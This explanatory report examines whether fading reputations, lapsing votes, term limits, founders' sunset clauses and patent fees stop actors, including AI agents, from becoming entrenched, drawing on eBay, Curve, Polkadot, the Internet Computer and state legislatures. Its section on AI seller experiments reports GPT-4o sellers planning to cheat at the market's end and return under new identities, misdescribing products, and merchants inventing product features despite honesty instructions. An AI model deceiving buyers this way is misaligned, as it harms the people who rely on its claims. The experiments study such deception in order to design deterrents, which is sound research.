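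An AI agent can escape long-lasting bad reviews by abandoning its identity and returning as a newcomer, and a policy of keeping bad reviews for a long time makes newcomers more attractive. The policy therefore works only if new identities are expensive or the marketplace can link them to the same principal.

### Evidence from human markets

Field evidence confirms that people respond when a reputation is about to lose its value or when old records disappear. There is much less evidence on whether fading reputations make people more honest.

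In a 2010 study of eBay, the economists Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu found that negative feedback rose by 44 per cent before sellers left the site, according to *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). This fits the theory that sellers stop protecting a reputation they will not need. However, bad feedback may also have caused some sellers to leave. The figure does not show what share of sales newcomers gained.

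A date on which all ratings reset could create a similar problem, because a bad review the day before would have almost no effect on the seller. Exponential weighting avoids this because it has no reset date, and every job loses the same fraction of its weight over a given period.

Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo cite three studies, by David Musto, by Marieke Bos and Leonard Nakamura, and by Andres Liberman and colleagues, which found that removing old bankruptcies from credit reports, or changing how long records last, significantly affected people's access to credit. A fourth study found sizeable effects on employment. Borrowers with a deleted bankruptcy resemble sellers who return with a clean record, so this evidence is relevant to whether fading reputations let people back into a market. Access to credit does not imply repayment, though, and a lender who cannot see an old default may be making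 a worse decision.

Neither kind of evidence tests a rating window directly. A marketplace could test one by randomly assigning service categories to show either lifetime or twelve-month ratings, then comparing complaints and the share of sales that goes to sellers with few reviews.

### Experiments with AI sellers

Experiments with AI sellers suggest that reputation alone is a weak restraint on them. In the repair market described earlier, Erlei and Meub simulated 15 markets for each set of conditions, letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds in some markets but not in others. Recognition often made sellers slightly less likely to overcharge or to do too little work, but more likely to do unnecessary work. It had no consistent effect on the total benefit from trade.

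The sellers' goals mattered far more. Sellers given no special instructions or told to pursue their own interest kept trying to defraud buyers. Sellers told to care about fairness or about everyone's total earnings were almost always honest.

Two features of the design may have weakened reputation. Buyers knew only how a seller had treated them, so a cheated buyer could not warn the others. Everyone also knew which round would be the last. A purely self-interested seller has no reputation to protect in the last round. Because buyers know this, the seller has none to protect in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

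Lei, Nguyen and colleagues gave AI sellers a public reputation that never faded. Buyers saw each seller's total number of positive and negative ratings. Both buyers and sellers ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. A seller made $4 by honestly selling a high-quality product, $1 by honestly selling a low-quality one, and $6 by passing off a low-quality product as high-quality.

Before the sellers acted, the researchers asked them about their plans. Every seller planned to exploit the end of the market, when ratings would no longer matter. About 63 per cent considered returning under a new identity, and 43 per cent planned to take advantage of the early rounds, before any ratings had appeared. These are stated plans, and asking about them may have prompted the sellers to consider cheating. But the sellers did cheat, misdescribing the product in an average of 46 of 357 sales.

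The researchers then let sellers attach a warrant to a product. The seller deposited money, $8 for a product advertised as high quality, and lost it if a buyer successfully challenged the description. A challenge cost the buyer $1. Cheating with a warrant earns, on average, $6 minus $8 times the chance of a challenge, so it is less profitable than selling an honest high-quality product once that chance exceeds 25 per cent.

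| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 357 | 462 |
| Sales of misdescribed products | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' profit | 1,234 | 1,625 |
| Buyers' benefit | 776 | 1,485 |

Warrants cut the share of dishonest sales from about 13 to 3 per cent, which supports the case for deposits in the model of agents with disposable identities. But each version had only five runs, and the benefit was less reliable in a price war, where dishonest sales averaged 8 with warrants and 10 without. Lei and colleagues did not measure how much newcomers sold.

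A third experiment used a reputation system in which penalties fade. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, had competing AI merchants write product listings. Even when told to be honest, the merchants invented product features in 63 to 80 per cent of listings, depending on the model. The platform could not check the claims and received only complaints, some of them mistaken.

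Each merchant's reputation ran from 0 to 1. In every round it moved part of the way to 1, then fell by a penalty if complaints were high. If the recovery rate is 10 per cent, a merchant that falls to 0.5 climbs back above 0.75 in seven rounds without new complaints. This recovery is the opposite of the decay that would limit a dominant agent, because a merchant at the top stays there without doing anything.

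Two features of the penalty could be used in a system where reputation fades. It applies only when complaints exceed a threshold of about 7.5 per cent, so that honest merchants do not suffer for mistaken complaints. It also grows with reputation, because buyers check trusted merchants less carefully and fewer of their lies lead to complaints. With the paper's settings, the penalty for the same excess of complaints is about twice as large for a merchant with a reputation of 0.9 as for one with 0.3. Such a rule would make it harder to keep a leading position dishonestly.

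The merchants became much more honest when lying lost them sales, but the penalty worked through a short note that the system added when a merchant's reputation fell. The note told the merchant to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider what might have reduced them. The merchants then began to remove false claims. Describing the reputation rule in their instructions did not have this effect. Merchants whose reputation stayed high whatever they wrote never received the note and kept inventing features.

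Yang and colleagues found this pattern in all four models they tested. It shows that the economic theory assumes a worker will notice the consequences of a bad result and act on them. An AI agent may not connect a lost sale with something it wrote three rounds earlier. A platform can warn any agent whose score drops, but it cannot make another company's agent respond.

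## What happened when voting weight was made to lapse?

When votes lapse, power moves from absent members to active ones, who may include the largest holders. On the Internet Computer, a blockchain network, more than a fifth of voting power lapsed in March 2025, and the founding organisation's share rose from 20 to 25.5 per cent. On the trading platform Curve, votes fade continuously, yet one intermediary has controlled about half of them for more than four years. The voters were people and companies, not AI agents, and most of the evidence comes from forum posts, official documents and industry websites. Nobody appears to have compared the same organisation with and without a lapse rule.

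Many online organisations give members votes in proportion to the digital tokens they hold. A few large holders often decide the result because they own many of the tokens and most other members rarely vote.

Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Voting-Bloc Entropy*, give an example in which half of all tokens do not vote, and the smaller holders who do vote favour a proposal by two to one. Large holders with 12.6 per cent of all tokens can then defeat it. If everyone voted and the smaller holders split in the same way, the large holders would need just over 25 per cent. If the absent half were removed from the count, the large holders would still win, with 25.2 per cent of the remaining tokens.

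### Colony: votes that depend on recent work

Colony is software for running organisations on a blockchain. Members earn reputation when the organisation pays them in its own token, and reputation gives them votes in the area where they did the work. They cannot sell it or give it away. According to Colony's *Reputation*, a member's reputation halves every 600,000 blocks (batches of transactions that the blockchain records together), or about every 3.5 months. This conversion assumes a new block roughly every 15 seconds. With a block every five seconds, reputation would halve every five weeks.

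Rea, Kronovet and colleagues (2018), in *Colony Technical White Paper*, planned to give voting weight a half-life of 90 days. They wanted votes to reflect recent contributions and did not want a temporary swing in the token's price to affect the balance of power permanently.

Nobody in a new organisation has earned any reputation, so the first person to receive a payment would control every decision in the area where they were paid. Colony therefore lets founders start with some reputation, but this advantage decays unless they keep earning more.

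Decay also affects income. When an organisation shares out its revenue, each member can claim this fraction of it:

√(share of tokens × share of reputation)

A member with 40 per cent of both the tokens and the reputation can claim 40 per cent. If the member stops working and their share of the reputation falls to 2.5 per cent, their claim falls to 10 per cent, even though they still own 40 per cent of the tokens.

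Members renew their reputation through new paid work, but those with the most votes can influence who gets paid. A majority could keep approving payments to itself, and each payment would renew its reputation.

Rea and colleagues described their figures as suggestions that they would review as they got evidence from real use. No published study appears to show how many organisations rely on the system, or whether their leaders change more often than leaders elsewhere.

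### Curve: an intermediary that always renews

People use Curve to exchange digital currencies. Holders of its token, CRV, get votes by locking their tokens for up to four years. Some of these votes decide which parts of the platform receive newly issued CRV, so they are worth money. Deng, Katara and colleagues, in *Voter Behavior in Blockchain Governance*, explain that a holder's voting power falls in a straight line to zero as the lock runs out:

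votes = tokens × years left on the lock / 4

A holder who locks 1,000 tokens for four years has 1,000 votes at first, 500 after two years and none at the end, when they can take the tokens back. Extending the lock to four years again restores all 1,000 votes. A holder who does this every week loses almost no votes, but can never sell the tokens.

Fading votes did not stop one person from gaining control early on. In August 2020, soon after the token's launch, FXStreet's *Curve Finance founder ends up with 71% of the voting power* (2020) reported that the founder, Michael Egorov, had locked more than 620,000 tokens for four years. This gave him most of the votes because other holders had locked very few. He was reportedly trying to stop another project from taking control in the same way.

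Egorov's majority did not last, but another large block of votes soon replaced it. Convex is a service that locks CRV for other people and gives them a tradable token in return. DeFi Insights Hub's *What is Convex Finance* (2026) says that Convex locks every deposit permanently, so its holdings can only grow. DEXTools' *What Is Convex Finance* (2026) puts its share of Curve's votes at more than 50 per cent in late 2021 and roughly 49 per cent in May 2026. Blockchain News' *Curve Finance (CRV) Fee Share Jumps to 44%* (2026) repeats a trader's figure of 52 per cent from January 2026. These sources are weak, but they agree that Convex has about half of the votes.

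Decay can help an intermediary like Convex. Suppose Convex and a group of independent holders each lock 100 tokens for four years, and only Convex keeps extending its lock.

| | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex's votes | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Independent holders' votes | 100 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| Convex's share | 50% | 57% | 67% | 80% |

Convex's real share has stayed near half, so other holders must also have extended their locks or added new tokens. Deng and colleagues found that 67.2 per cent of Curve's voters chose the four-year lock. The largest holders slightly preferred shorter locks, perhaps because they had enough votes anyway. On average, only 38 per cent of locked tokens were used in votes.

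People who lock Convex's own token for at least 16 weeks decide how Convex votes on the distribution of new CRV, so Convex does not own all this power in the way that Egorov owned his. But according to Blockworks' *Token Transparency Convex Finance* (2026), a single wallet casts the votes, and any three of its five key holders can operate it.

According to Blockworks' *Token Transparency Curve* (2026), a proposal needs 30 per cent turnout and 51 per cent support. Convex can therefore reach that turnout alone, and it can defeat almost any proposal it opposes. In December 2025, Curve's developers asked for a grant of 17 million CRV. *Curve governance power shift* (CM, 2025) reports that Convex and another project, Yearn, voted against the grant and together had enough votes to sway the result.

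On Curve, voting power stayed concentrated even though voting weight decayed continuously. The decay may not have caused the concentration, because Convex also attracted deposits by letting people earn rewards from CRV without giving up the ability to sell.

### Polkadot: renewal that takes some thought

On Curve, holders can renew their votes without anyone else's approval. Polkadot, a network that connects blockchains, has a stricter rule for its Technical Fellowship, a group of developers and other experts with numbered ranks. Members must regularly ask to keep their rank or risk demotion.

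Köcher explains in *Retain Bastian Köcher at Fellowship Rank VI* that he has to apply every six months to keep his rank. Members two ranks above an applicant normally vote on the request, but nobody is two ranks above Köcher, so Polkadot's token holders vote on his. His application for March to September 2025 described his work on faster block production and a same-day fix for a bug that could have halted the network. He kept his rank. *Polkadot Digest 25 February 2026* (2026) reported that his next application was passing unanimously. Junior members also have to present their work. The applicant in *Retain polka.dom at rank 1* listed code reviews and bugs that others had missed.

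This kind of renewal tests whether a member is still useful, so logging in twice a year is not enough to pass. But senior members judge junior ones, which could help a group at the top protect its allies. At the highest rank, token holders decide, so wealth matters again. Two approvals of a productive developer also reveal little about how the rule treats less productive members. The number of demotions would be more informative.

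Polkadot has a separate problem with old votes. Token holders nominate validators, the operators who earn rewards for checking transactions, and a nomination stays in force until the holder changes it. Tabrizi (2024) argues in *RFC-0104* that validators who received early nominations "effectively achieve tenure" however well they perform. Some raise their fees once their support is secure, knowing that few nominators will notice. New validators have to compete with validators who are still backed by people who stopped paying attention years ago.

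Tabrizi proposes that a nomination keep its full weight for about a month, then lose weight steadily over the next five:

| Months since last nomination | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |

Suppose an established validator has 1,000 tokens of support from people who never return, and a newcomer has 500 tokens from people who renew every month. The newcomer moves ahead after three and a half months. Under the present rules, it would stay behind indefinitely.

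The proposal has no renewal button, so nominators have to submit their list of validators again. Tabrizi hopes this small effort will make them reconsider the list. But they can submit the same one, so a simple program could resubmit it for them every month.

The rule would also leave some advantages intact. A validator's own tokens would not lose weight, so a rich validator could keep its place without much outside support. People who nominate through a shared pool would rely on its operator, whose single submission would renew the choice for every member, a role like that of Convex. Active nominators would receive any rewards lost by inactive nominators of the same validator, so those who kept their influence would also earn more.

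Polkadot has not adopted the rule. The proposal's page, *Stale Nomination Reward Curve* (2024), shows that it was once labelled to mean that nobody was pursuing it. Tabrizi reopened it on 1 May 2026, and it then needed three formal reviews. He also published working code in *Implement RFC #104* (2026), but left the rule switched off on Polkadot until the proposal is approved.

### The Internet Computer: a fifth of the votes lapse

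The best evidence comes from the Internet Computer, where a lapse rule took effect on a known date and users recorded the totals before and after. The DFINITY Foundation created the network and is its largest voter. Token holders lock their tokens to vote on changes such as software upgrades, and on motions, which set general policy. They can vote directly or follow another voter, whose choices the software then copies for them.

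Many holders followed DFINITY only because it was the default. According to *DFINITY Foundation’s approach to voting on Governance proposals*, the foundation generally abstained from motions for a time because its followers' votes might have outweighed everyone else's. Some of these followers never came back to check their settings, so DFINITY kept their votes.

In April 2022, voters approved a community proposal to cancel a holder's choice of whom to follow unless the holder confirmed it every six months. *Periodic Followee Confirmation Follow-Up* explains that one aim was to ensure well-known voters still had their followers' support. The stricter version released in January 2025 requires holders to vote, change whom they follow or confirm their existing choice at least once every six months. If they do none of these, their voting power falls to zero over the next month, and the network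 then cancels their choice of whom to follow. They also stop earning rewards for voting.

The first deadline was 2 March 2025. Forum users read the results from the network's public dashboard. A participant in the discussion *Periodic confirmation of following is released!* gave the figures for mid-March, and *Redesign Periodic Followee Confirmation* contains later ones.

| | Before the deadline | Mid-March 2025 | 27 March 2025 |
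|---|---|---|---|
| Total voting power | 497 million | 431 million | 389 million |
| DFINITY's own share | 20.0% | 23.0% | 25.5% |
| Share on motions, including followers | 34.1% | 38.7% | 42% |

DFINITY's share rose because the total fell by 108 million votes while its own votes stayed at about 99 million. The decline was due to continue for a few more days after the last count. Some holders may since have regained their full voting power, which any of the three actions restores immediately.

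### Why some shares rose and others fell

A simple formula explains these changes. Let b be a group's share before the rule, q the fraction of all votes that lapsed, and a the fraction of those lapsed votes that belonged to the group. If nobody changes sides, then:

new share = (b − a·q) / (1 − q)

The group's share falls only if a is greater than b, that is, if the group had more than its proportional share of the absent voters. None of DFINITY's votes lapsed, so a was 0. With b at 20.03 per cent and q at 0.217, the formula gives 25.6 per cent, close to the reported 25.53.

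On motions, the formula suggests that DFINITY's followers cast only about 5 per cent of the votes that lapsed. This is plausible because the network had cancelled everyone's following on motions some years earlier. Turnout then dropped to about 40 per cent and recovered to about 60, as DFINITY's staff noted in *Periodic confirmation of following is released!*. Most absent holders were therefore already not voting on motions.

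Technical decisions were different, because most absent holders still followed DFINITY on them. By mid-March, about 66 million votes had lapsed. In *Periodic confirmation of following is released!*, a critic of the rule added DFINITY's votes to those of its followers on three topics. The last column shows the lowest share that lapsing alone could have produced, if every lapsed vote had belonged to a follower of DFINITY.

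| Topic | Before | Mid-March 2025 | Lowest share from lapsing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing applications | 94.8% | 87.8% | 94.0% |
| Administering the network's machines | 86% | 81.7% | 83.9% |
| Installing approved software versions | 94.5% | 97.1% | 93.7% |

On the first topic, lapsing can explain at most 0.8 points of the seven-point fall. The critic attributed the fall to about 30 million votes whose holders had stopped following DFINITY and were casting their own votes. The new rule may have prompted them to reconsider, but they might have stopped following DFINITY anyway. If the rule did prompt them, its main benefit came from making active people choose again, not from removing inactive ones.

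Another participant objected that installing software matters little, because voters have already approved the version in an earlier vote. He expected DFINITY's share to have fallen on that earlier vote and on four other topics, and asked for the figures, but the critic declined to compile them.

All these figures are uncertain because the network does not publish how many votes follow each voter. *Graph of follower relationships for known neurons* explains that people have to estimate this from the jump in the count when a well-known voter takes part. The jump can vary from one proposal to the next.

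### Did DFINITY become more powerful?

The larger shares gave DFINITY more power over whether a proposal passes immediately, which requires support from more than half of all voting power. Without that majority, voting continues until the deadline, and the votes cast decide the result.

Before the rule took effect, an immediate majority required about 249 million votes. DFINITY and its followers had about 170 million on motions, 79 million short of being able to decide them alone. By 27 March they had dropped to about 164 million, but a majority required only 195 million, so they were 31 million short.

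The rule made little difference on motions when a vote ran until the deadline, because most of the absent holders had not been voting on motions before the rule either.

The main critic, who posts as Accumulating.icp, argued in *Redesign Periodic Followee Confirmation* that every locked token should count because it is somebody's money and helps to protect the network. He compared absent holders to shareholders who abstain. Absent holders already lose their rewards, and he thought their absence should not also make it easier for others to reach a majority. He added that an attacker would now need about 22 per cent fewer votes to take control.

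He wanted the network to return to the 2022 plan, which cancelled old choices of whom to follow but left absent holders' votes in the total. DFINITY's staff replied in *Redesign Periodic Followee Confirmation* that absent holders take no part in the decision under either plan. That is right about the votes cast, but under the 2022 plan DFINITY and its remaining followers would still have needed 249 million votes for an immediate majority. The staff also pointed out that voters had approved the final design, including the loss of voting power, in a separate motion.

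Supporters of the rule made several other arguments:

- **Dead votes build up.** People die, lose their passwords or give up on the project. If 3 per cent of votes became permanently inactive each year and nobody replaced them, no proposal could win an immediate majority after 23 years.
- **Organisations need workable quorums.** One participant described a board of five that needs three members present. If two members never come, the board eventually replaces them instead of waiting for them forever.
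- **Urgent repairs need quick votes.** If too many holders are absent, the network may be unable to approve a security fix in time.
- **Absent holders' tokens are hard to use in an attack.** In *Periodic confirmation*, a discussion of the design before its release, DFINITY's staff argued that an attacker could not easily buy these locked tokens or persuade their owners to follow.

The staff also suggested that voters who owed their power to absent followers would become weaker. Under the formula, DFINITY's share on the technical topics could fall only slightly even if it lost every absent follower, because it had between 86 and 95 per cent of the vote. A voter with 30 per cent of the total and half of the absent followers would have lost much more.

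Supporters have a good case that excluding abandoned votes helps a network make decisions, and a network that cannot approve repairs is also unsafe. But the rule did little to spread power among the people who remained.

Another part of the voting system works in the opposite direction. Williams and Assmann (2026), in *Mission 70 and Accelerating the Internet Computer Economy*, give the formula for voting power:

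votes = tokens × lock bonus × age bonus

At the time, the lock bonus ranged from 1 to 2, depending on how long the holder agreed to wait before getting the tokens back. Unlike on Curve, the waiting period began to shrink only when the holder asked to leave. The age bonus rises from 1 to 1.25 over four years. A long-standing holder with the longest lock could have 2.5 votes per token, while a newcomer with the shortest lock had one. Williams and Assmann, who work for DFINITY, proposed reducing the longest lock from eight years to two but raising its bonus to 3, which would bring the highest weight to 3.75 votes per token. A network can thus remove votes from inactive holders and still favour established holders over newcomers.

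### How to tell whether power has spread

A proper test would compare the distribution of votes before and after the rule. *Blockchain Governance and Liquid Democracy* (Schmid and Shestakov, 2024) provides a partial starting point for the Internet Computer. Using data from January 2023, it reports a Gini coefficient of 0.844 and a Nakamoto coefficient of 247. The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of holders who together have at least 51 per cent of the votes and so could take control.

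The figures cover only about 18,000 of the network's 152,000 locked holdings and leave out followers. If 247 holders all follow DFINITY, they act as one voter. No comparable study from after March 2025 appears to exist.

Researchers who repeat the calculation will have to decide how to treat holders whose voting weight has lapsed. Suppose four people have one vote each and one of those votes lapses.

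| | Before | After, lapsed holder counted as having zero votes | After, lapsed holder left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Herfindahl index | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Nakamoto coefficient | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The Gini coefficient can show no change even when the number of people needed to outvote everyone else has fallen from three to two. The other two measures show this change whether or not the Gini coefficient does.

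### Which leaders lose power

A lapse rule works best against a leader who depends on support that other people gave and then neglected, such as a Polkadot validator with years-old nominations. It does little against a leader who owns the votes and keeps renewing them, such as DFINITY with its own tokens. It can also strengthen an intermediary that renews on behalf of others.

AI agents would probably be among those who gain when votes lapse, because they can stay constantly active with very little effort. Suppose agents have 30 of 100 votes and people have the other 70. If half of the people's votes lapse and the agents keep all of theirs, the agents' share rises to 46 per cent. Renewal that depends on other people's approval, as in Polkadot's Fellowship, would be harder to automate. But members there can still renew any number of times, which a strict political term limit would prevent.

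## Do term limits and sunset clauses prevent entrenchment?

Term limits and sunset clauses can remove a holder from power, but they do not determine who gains it next. In US state legislatures, term limits forced out long-serving members, and some of the legislature's influence passed to governors and officials. Companies whose founders hold extra votes tend to lose value relative to similar companies after about seven years, yet few founders give up those votes voluntarily. Patent expiry disperses power most clearly, because anyone may then use the invention. All this evidence comes from people and companies, so applying it to AI agents is an inference.

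### Term limits and turnover

Ballotpedia's *Impact of term limits on state legislative elections in 2024* reports that at least 90 per cent of state legislators who ran for re-election won in each election year from 1972 to 2014, except 1974, when 88 per cent did. Frustration with this led voters in many states to adopt term limits in the 1990s. Sixteen states have them now, according to Ballotpedia's *State legislative term limits*. Six ban members who reach the limit from that chamber for life, while the others let them return after a break, usually of two years.

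A term limit guarantees a minimum level of turnover. If elections are held every two years and nobody may serve more than eight, at least a quarter of the members must leave at each election, on average. With a 12-year limit, the minimum is a sixth. *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (Niemi and Rulison, 2011) explains that turnover fell from more than 50 per cent in the 1930s to less than 25 per cent in the 1980s, so a 12-year limit might change little, while a six-year limit would change a lot.

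In five states, at least 30 per cent of legislative races in 2024 had no incumbent running, and all five states have term limits. The three states with the fewest open seats, at less than 6 per cent, do not have term limits. These figures come from Ballotpedia's *Open state legislative seats reach second-lowest point in eight election cycles*.

A limit that starts for everyone on the same date can also remove most of a legislature at once. In Michigan, 60 per cent of the lower house was new in 1998, and later 84 per cent of the upper house was new. A platform could avoid this by staggering the end dates.

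Turnover did not bring in a different kind of politician. Niemi and Rulison find that the newcomers had at least as much experience of elected office as legislators in other states, and were just as interested in a political career. The proportion of women was no higher. Many of those who had to leave took posts in a party, on the legislature's staff or in local government. In states with limits of six to eight years, moves from the lower house to the upper house rose by 150 per cent between 1994 and 2002. More than 20 senators who had reached their limit moved to the lower house.

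Term limits can even protect incumbents until the limit forces them out. *Out with the Old, In with the Republicans* (Butcher, 2025) cites research showing that challengers became rare in term-limited states and incumbents became safer. A likely reason is that ambitious challengers would rather wait for an open seat than run against an incumbent. Rivals in a market could likewise wait instead of competing if they expected a dominant agent to lose its position on a known date.

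### Less effort in the last term

Legislators who cannot run again do less of the work that voters can see. In 14 term-limited states, they missed about 12.7 per cent of votes in their final term, compared with about 10 per cent otherwise. They also sponsored 1.3 to 1.6 fewer bills, from an average of 27, and had about 8 per cent less committee responsibility. These figures compare each legislator's final term with their earlier ones and adjust for changes among colleagues who could still run, so they do not simply reflect differences between legislators who stay and those who leave early.

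The drop was larger where the ban was for life, which suggests that the loss of future elections caused it. Similarly, eBay sellers who are about to leave the site no longer need a good reputation. But the legislators may have put their time into less visible work, and party leaders may have given some committee posts to members who needed to impress voters. The legislators' voting positions hardly changed.

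Losing some of this effort may not harm the public. Aidt and Shvets, in *Distributive Politics and Electoral Incentives*, studied seven states and found that legislators brought less state money to their districts when they could not run again. This may disappoint a district's voters without harming taxpayers elsewhere. In a market for AI agents, the equivalent would be an agent that stops competing for good reviews near its end date. Clients would benefit if it had been gaming the reviews, but suffer if it had been earning them through careful work.

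### Where the legislators' power went

The best evidence on how term limits affect the balance of power is a 2002 survey of legislators in all 50 states. *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (Carey, Niemi and colleagues, 2006) found that limits spread power within legislatures by weakening majority party leaders and committee chairs, but also shifted some influence over legislation from legislatures to governors and the state bureaucracy. An earlier book by three of the same researchers, *Term Limits in State Legislatures*, adds that legislative staff may have gained influence too. These results rest largely on legislators' perceptions, and nobody can measure a governor's influence as directly as turnover.

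This is probably because new legislators have to learn how a budget works from people who have handled many of them, including career officials, who face no eight-year limit. If a marketplace rotated the AI agents on its rule-making committee, the operator's permanent staff and any service that briefed new members might gain influence in the same way.

Critics of term limits expected lobbyists to gain for the same reason. Civil Beat describes supporting evidence from a 2001 survey of lobbyists in five term-limited states. Michigan Public's *Research on term limits shows lobbyists, special interests win* (2017) reports a similar conclusion from 13 years of research in Michigan.

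Strickland and Crosson (2022), in *K Street on main*, found an effect in the other direction. They measured how concentrated lobbying was in the American states from 1986 to 2013, using lists of registered lobbyists and their clients. Their score is the share of all possible pairs of clients that had a lobbyist in common, so it is 0 if no two clients share a lobbyist and 1 if a single lobbyist represents them all.

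The average score, which is the proportion of possible pairs of clients with a lobbyist in common, rose from 0.017 in 1989 to 0.032 in 2011. After allowing for other differences, it was about 0.0053 lower in states with term limits. In a state with 100 clients, and so 4,950 possible pairs, a score of 0.032 means about 158 pairs share a lobbyist, and term limits would reduce this by about 26. Strickland and Crosson attribute the reduction to leading lobbyists attracting clients by advertising their friendships with legislators, which lose their value when the legislators leave.

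Both findings can be true, because lobbyists as a group may have more influence over inexperienced legislators even as the best-connected lobbyists lose their advantage over the others. Strickland and Crosson did not measure how often lobbyists got the laws they wanted. The findings suggest that forced turnover among AI agents could break up exclusive relationships between those that make decisions and those that seek favours, even if it makes the decision-makers easier to persuade.

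Term limits also do not cover political parties. A member must leave after eight years, but the party can nominate a successor and keep the seat indefinitely. Butcher examined the Republicans' share of seats in all 50 states from 1992 to 2018. Republicans had promoted term limits when Democrats controlled many legislatures. Their share grew more in states with limits, and the effect increased the longer the limits had been in force. It became statistically clear only after about 15 years, and a simpler comparison of before and after the limits did not show it. Butcher notes that redistricting or a wider national shift could explain some of the result. If the effect is real, limits helped end the Democrats' long dominance and later strengthened Republican dominance.

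### Sunsets on founders' extra votes

Some companies sell shares to the public but give their founders shares with extra votes. Suppose a founder owns 10 per cent of a company in shares with ten votes each, and the public owns the other 90 per cent in shares with one vote each. The founder has 100 votes for every 90 held by the public, or about 53 per cent of the total, and can outvote everyone else.

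A sunset clause ends this arrangement by turning all shares into ordinary ones with one vote each. The trigger may be a date or an event, such as the founder's death. The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel proposed that the extra votes expire a set number of years after the company goes public, unless shareholders who are independent of the founder vote to renew them.

Bebchuk and Kastiel argue that extra votes are most useful when a company is young. A founder with an unusual plan may need protection from impatient investors. Later the plan has either succeeded or failed, and the company may need a different kind of manager. Founders also tend to sell shares while keeping most of their votes, so they bear less of the cost when they run the company for their own benefit.

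Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2018), in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, tested this on US companies that joined the stock market between 1980 and 2019. They matched 563 companies that had extra-vote shares with 563 that did not. The companies in each pair were in the same industry, were similar in size and joined the market within two years of each other. They measured value by Tobin's Q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets. At the end of the first year, the average was 3.20 for companies with extra-vote shares and 2.81 for the others. The table shows the gap after allowing for differences in size, profit, debt and other factors.

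| Years since joining the stock market | Companies with extra votes compared with the others (difference in Tobin's Q) |
|---|---|
| 1 | about +0.30 |
| 2 to 4 | +0.10 to +0.20 |
| 5 to 6 | about +0.10 |
| 7 to 8 | below zero |
| 9 or more | about −0.20 |

In two of the three further checks, the extra-vote companies fell behind only after nine years. Cremers and colleagues conclude that a sunset clause should not take effect before the seventh year.

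The decline was steepest at companies where the gap between insiders' voting power and their ownership widened. On average, insiders' share of the votes exceeded their share of the company by 14.7 percentage points in the first year and 22.7 points in the eighth. Many companies dropped out of the sample, so some of this rise may reflect which ones remained. By years seven and eight, companies where the gap had widened had lost about 0.5 of Tobin's Q relative to similar companies. Where it had not widened, the loss was about 0.2, which could be due to chance.

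The extra votes may not have caused the decline. Investors may have been so keen on certain companies that the founders could demand extra votes, and then lost enthusiasm. Cremers and colleagues found similar sales growth in both groups during the first three years, which is some evidence against this explanation, but they cannot rule it out.

### Do founders give up control by themselves?

A sunset clause would be unnecessary if founders gave up their extra votes once these became harmful. Sharfman (2018), in *SEC Commissioner Robert Jackson and Perpetual Dual Class Shares*, expects many to do so, arguing that they will sometimes find it worthwhile to sell the company or convert their shares. He also says that perhaps ten US companies went public in 2015 with extra votes that had no end date.

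Of 695 companies that had shares with extra votes, 124 (about 18 per cent) dropped the extra votes within nine years. This was most common four to six years after a company joined the stock market and became rarer after that. Many other companies left the stock market, so control that was meant to be permanent often ends, but usually not because the founder decided to share it.

The founder's incentives explain why. Suppose converting the shares would raise the value of a $1 billion company by $50 million. A founder who owns 10 per cent would gain $5 million, and would refuse if they valued control more than that. A founder with 30 per cent would gain $15 million and have more reason to agree. So founders become less likely to give up control as they sell their shares, while their control becomes more harmful to others.

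Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, have also directly compared companies with and without sunsets. Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, presented their preliminary results in a speech published as Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2018). The staff looked at 157 companies in which some shares carried extra votes, of which 86 had a sunset and 71 did not. According to Governance Intelligence's *SEC’s Jackson rejects permanent dual-class stock* (2018), companies without a sunset traded at a significant discount to those with one seven or more years after going public.

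Sharfman makes several good objections to the staff's analysis. The staff used a simple version of Tobin's Q that other scholars consider unreliable. Their data began in 2001, and many of the companies had gone public since 2013, so there was little evidence about the long term. They also counted Google as having a sunset because its founders' control ends when they die, but an end date several decades away can hardly explain a difference in value after seven years. The difference may instead arise because founders who agree to a sunset run their companies differently from those who refuse.

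### Do long projects need permanent control?

Founders may need years to complete a difficult project, and investors who want quick profits could stop it halfway. Sharfman adds that founders may keep their companies private if they cannot retain control, which would leave ordinary investors with fewer opportunities.

The evidence supports protection for a limited time. In the study by Cremers and colleagues, the early advantage was largest where a founder aged 49 or younger still helped run the company. These companies had a Tobin's Q about 0.57 higher than companies with neither extra votes nor a founder in charge, but they had lost the whole advantage by years seven and eight. A renewal vote could let a founder with an unfinished project continue if the other shareholders still believed in it.

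A founder who loses their extra votes under a sunset clause in year seven also keeps their shares, so they will still profit if a project succeeds in year ten. The risk is that new leaders will cancel the project first. An AI agent that had to give up a position entirely would have less reason to start long projects, unless it or its principal kept a share of the later income.

When a sunset takes effect, votes pass to shareholders in proportion to their holdings. This disperses power if many people own the shares, but a large investment fund could become the new dominant shareholder. The studies measured what companies were worth to investors, so they do not show how widely control spread.

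### Patents: a rising fee and a final date

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention. A US patent normally expires 20 years after the application. To keep it that long, the owner must also pay three renewal fees, which in 2025 were as follows for a large company:

| Time since the patent was granted | Fee |
|---|---|
| 3.5 years | $2,150 |
| 7.5 years | $4,040 |
| 11.5 years | $8,280 |

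Smaller owners pay less. Many European countries charge a fee every year instead, and it rises as the patent gets older.

Roughly half of US patents lapse early because their owners stop paying maintenance fees. Owners have a reason to drop patents that earn less than the fee, so the fees clear away many unused rights. They have almost no effect on the most valuable patents. A patented drug with sales of $1 billion a year brings in enough to cover the $8,280 fee in less than five minutes, so only the 20-year limit ends its monopoly.

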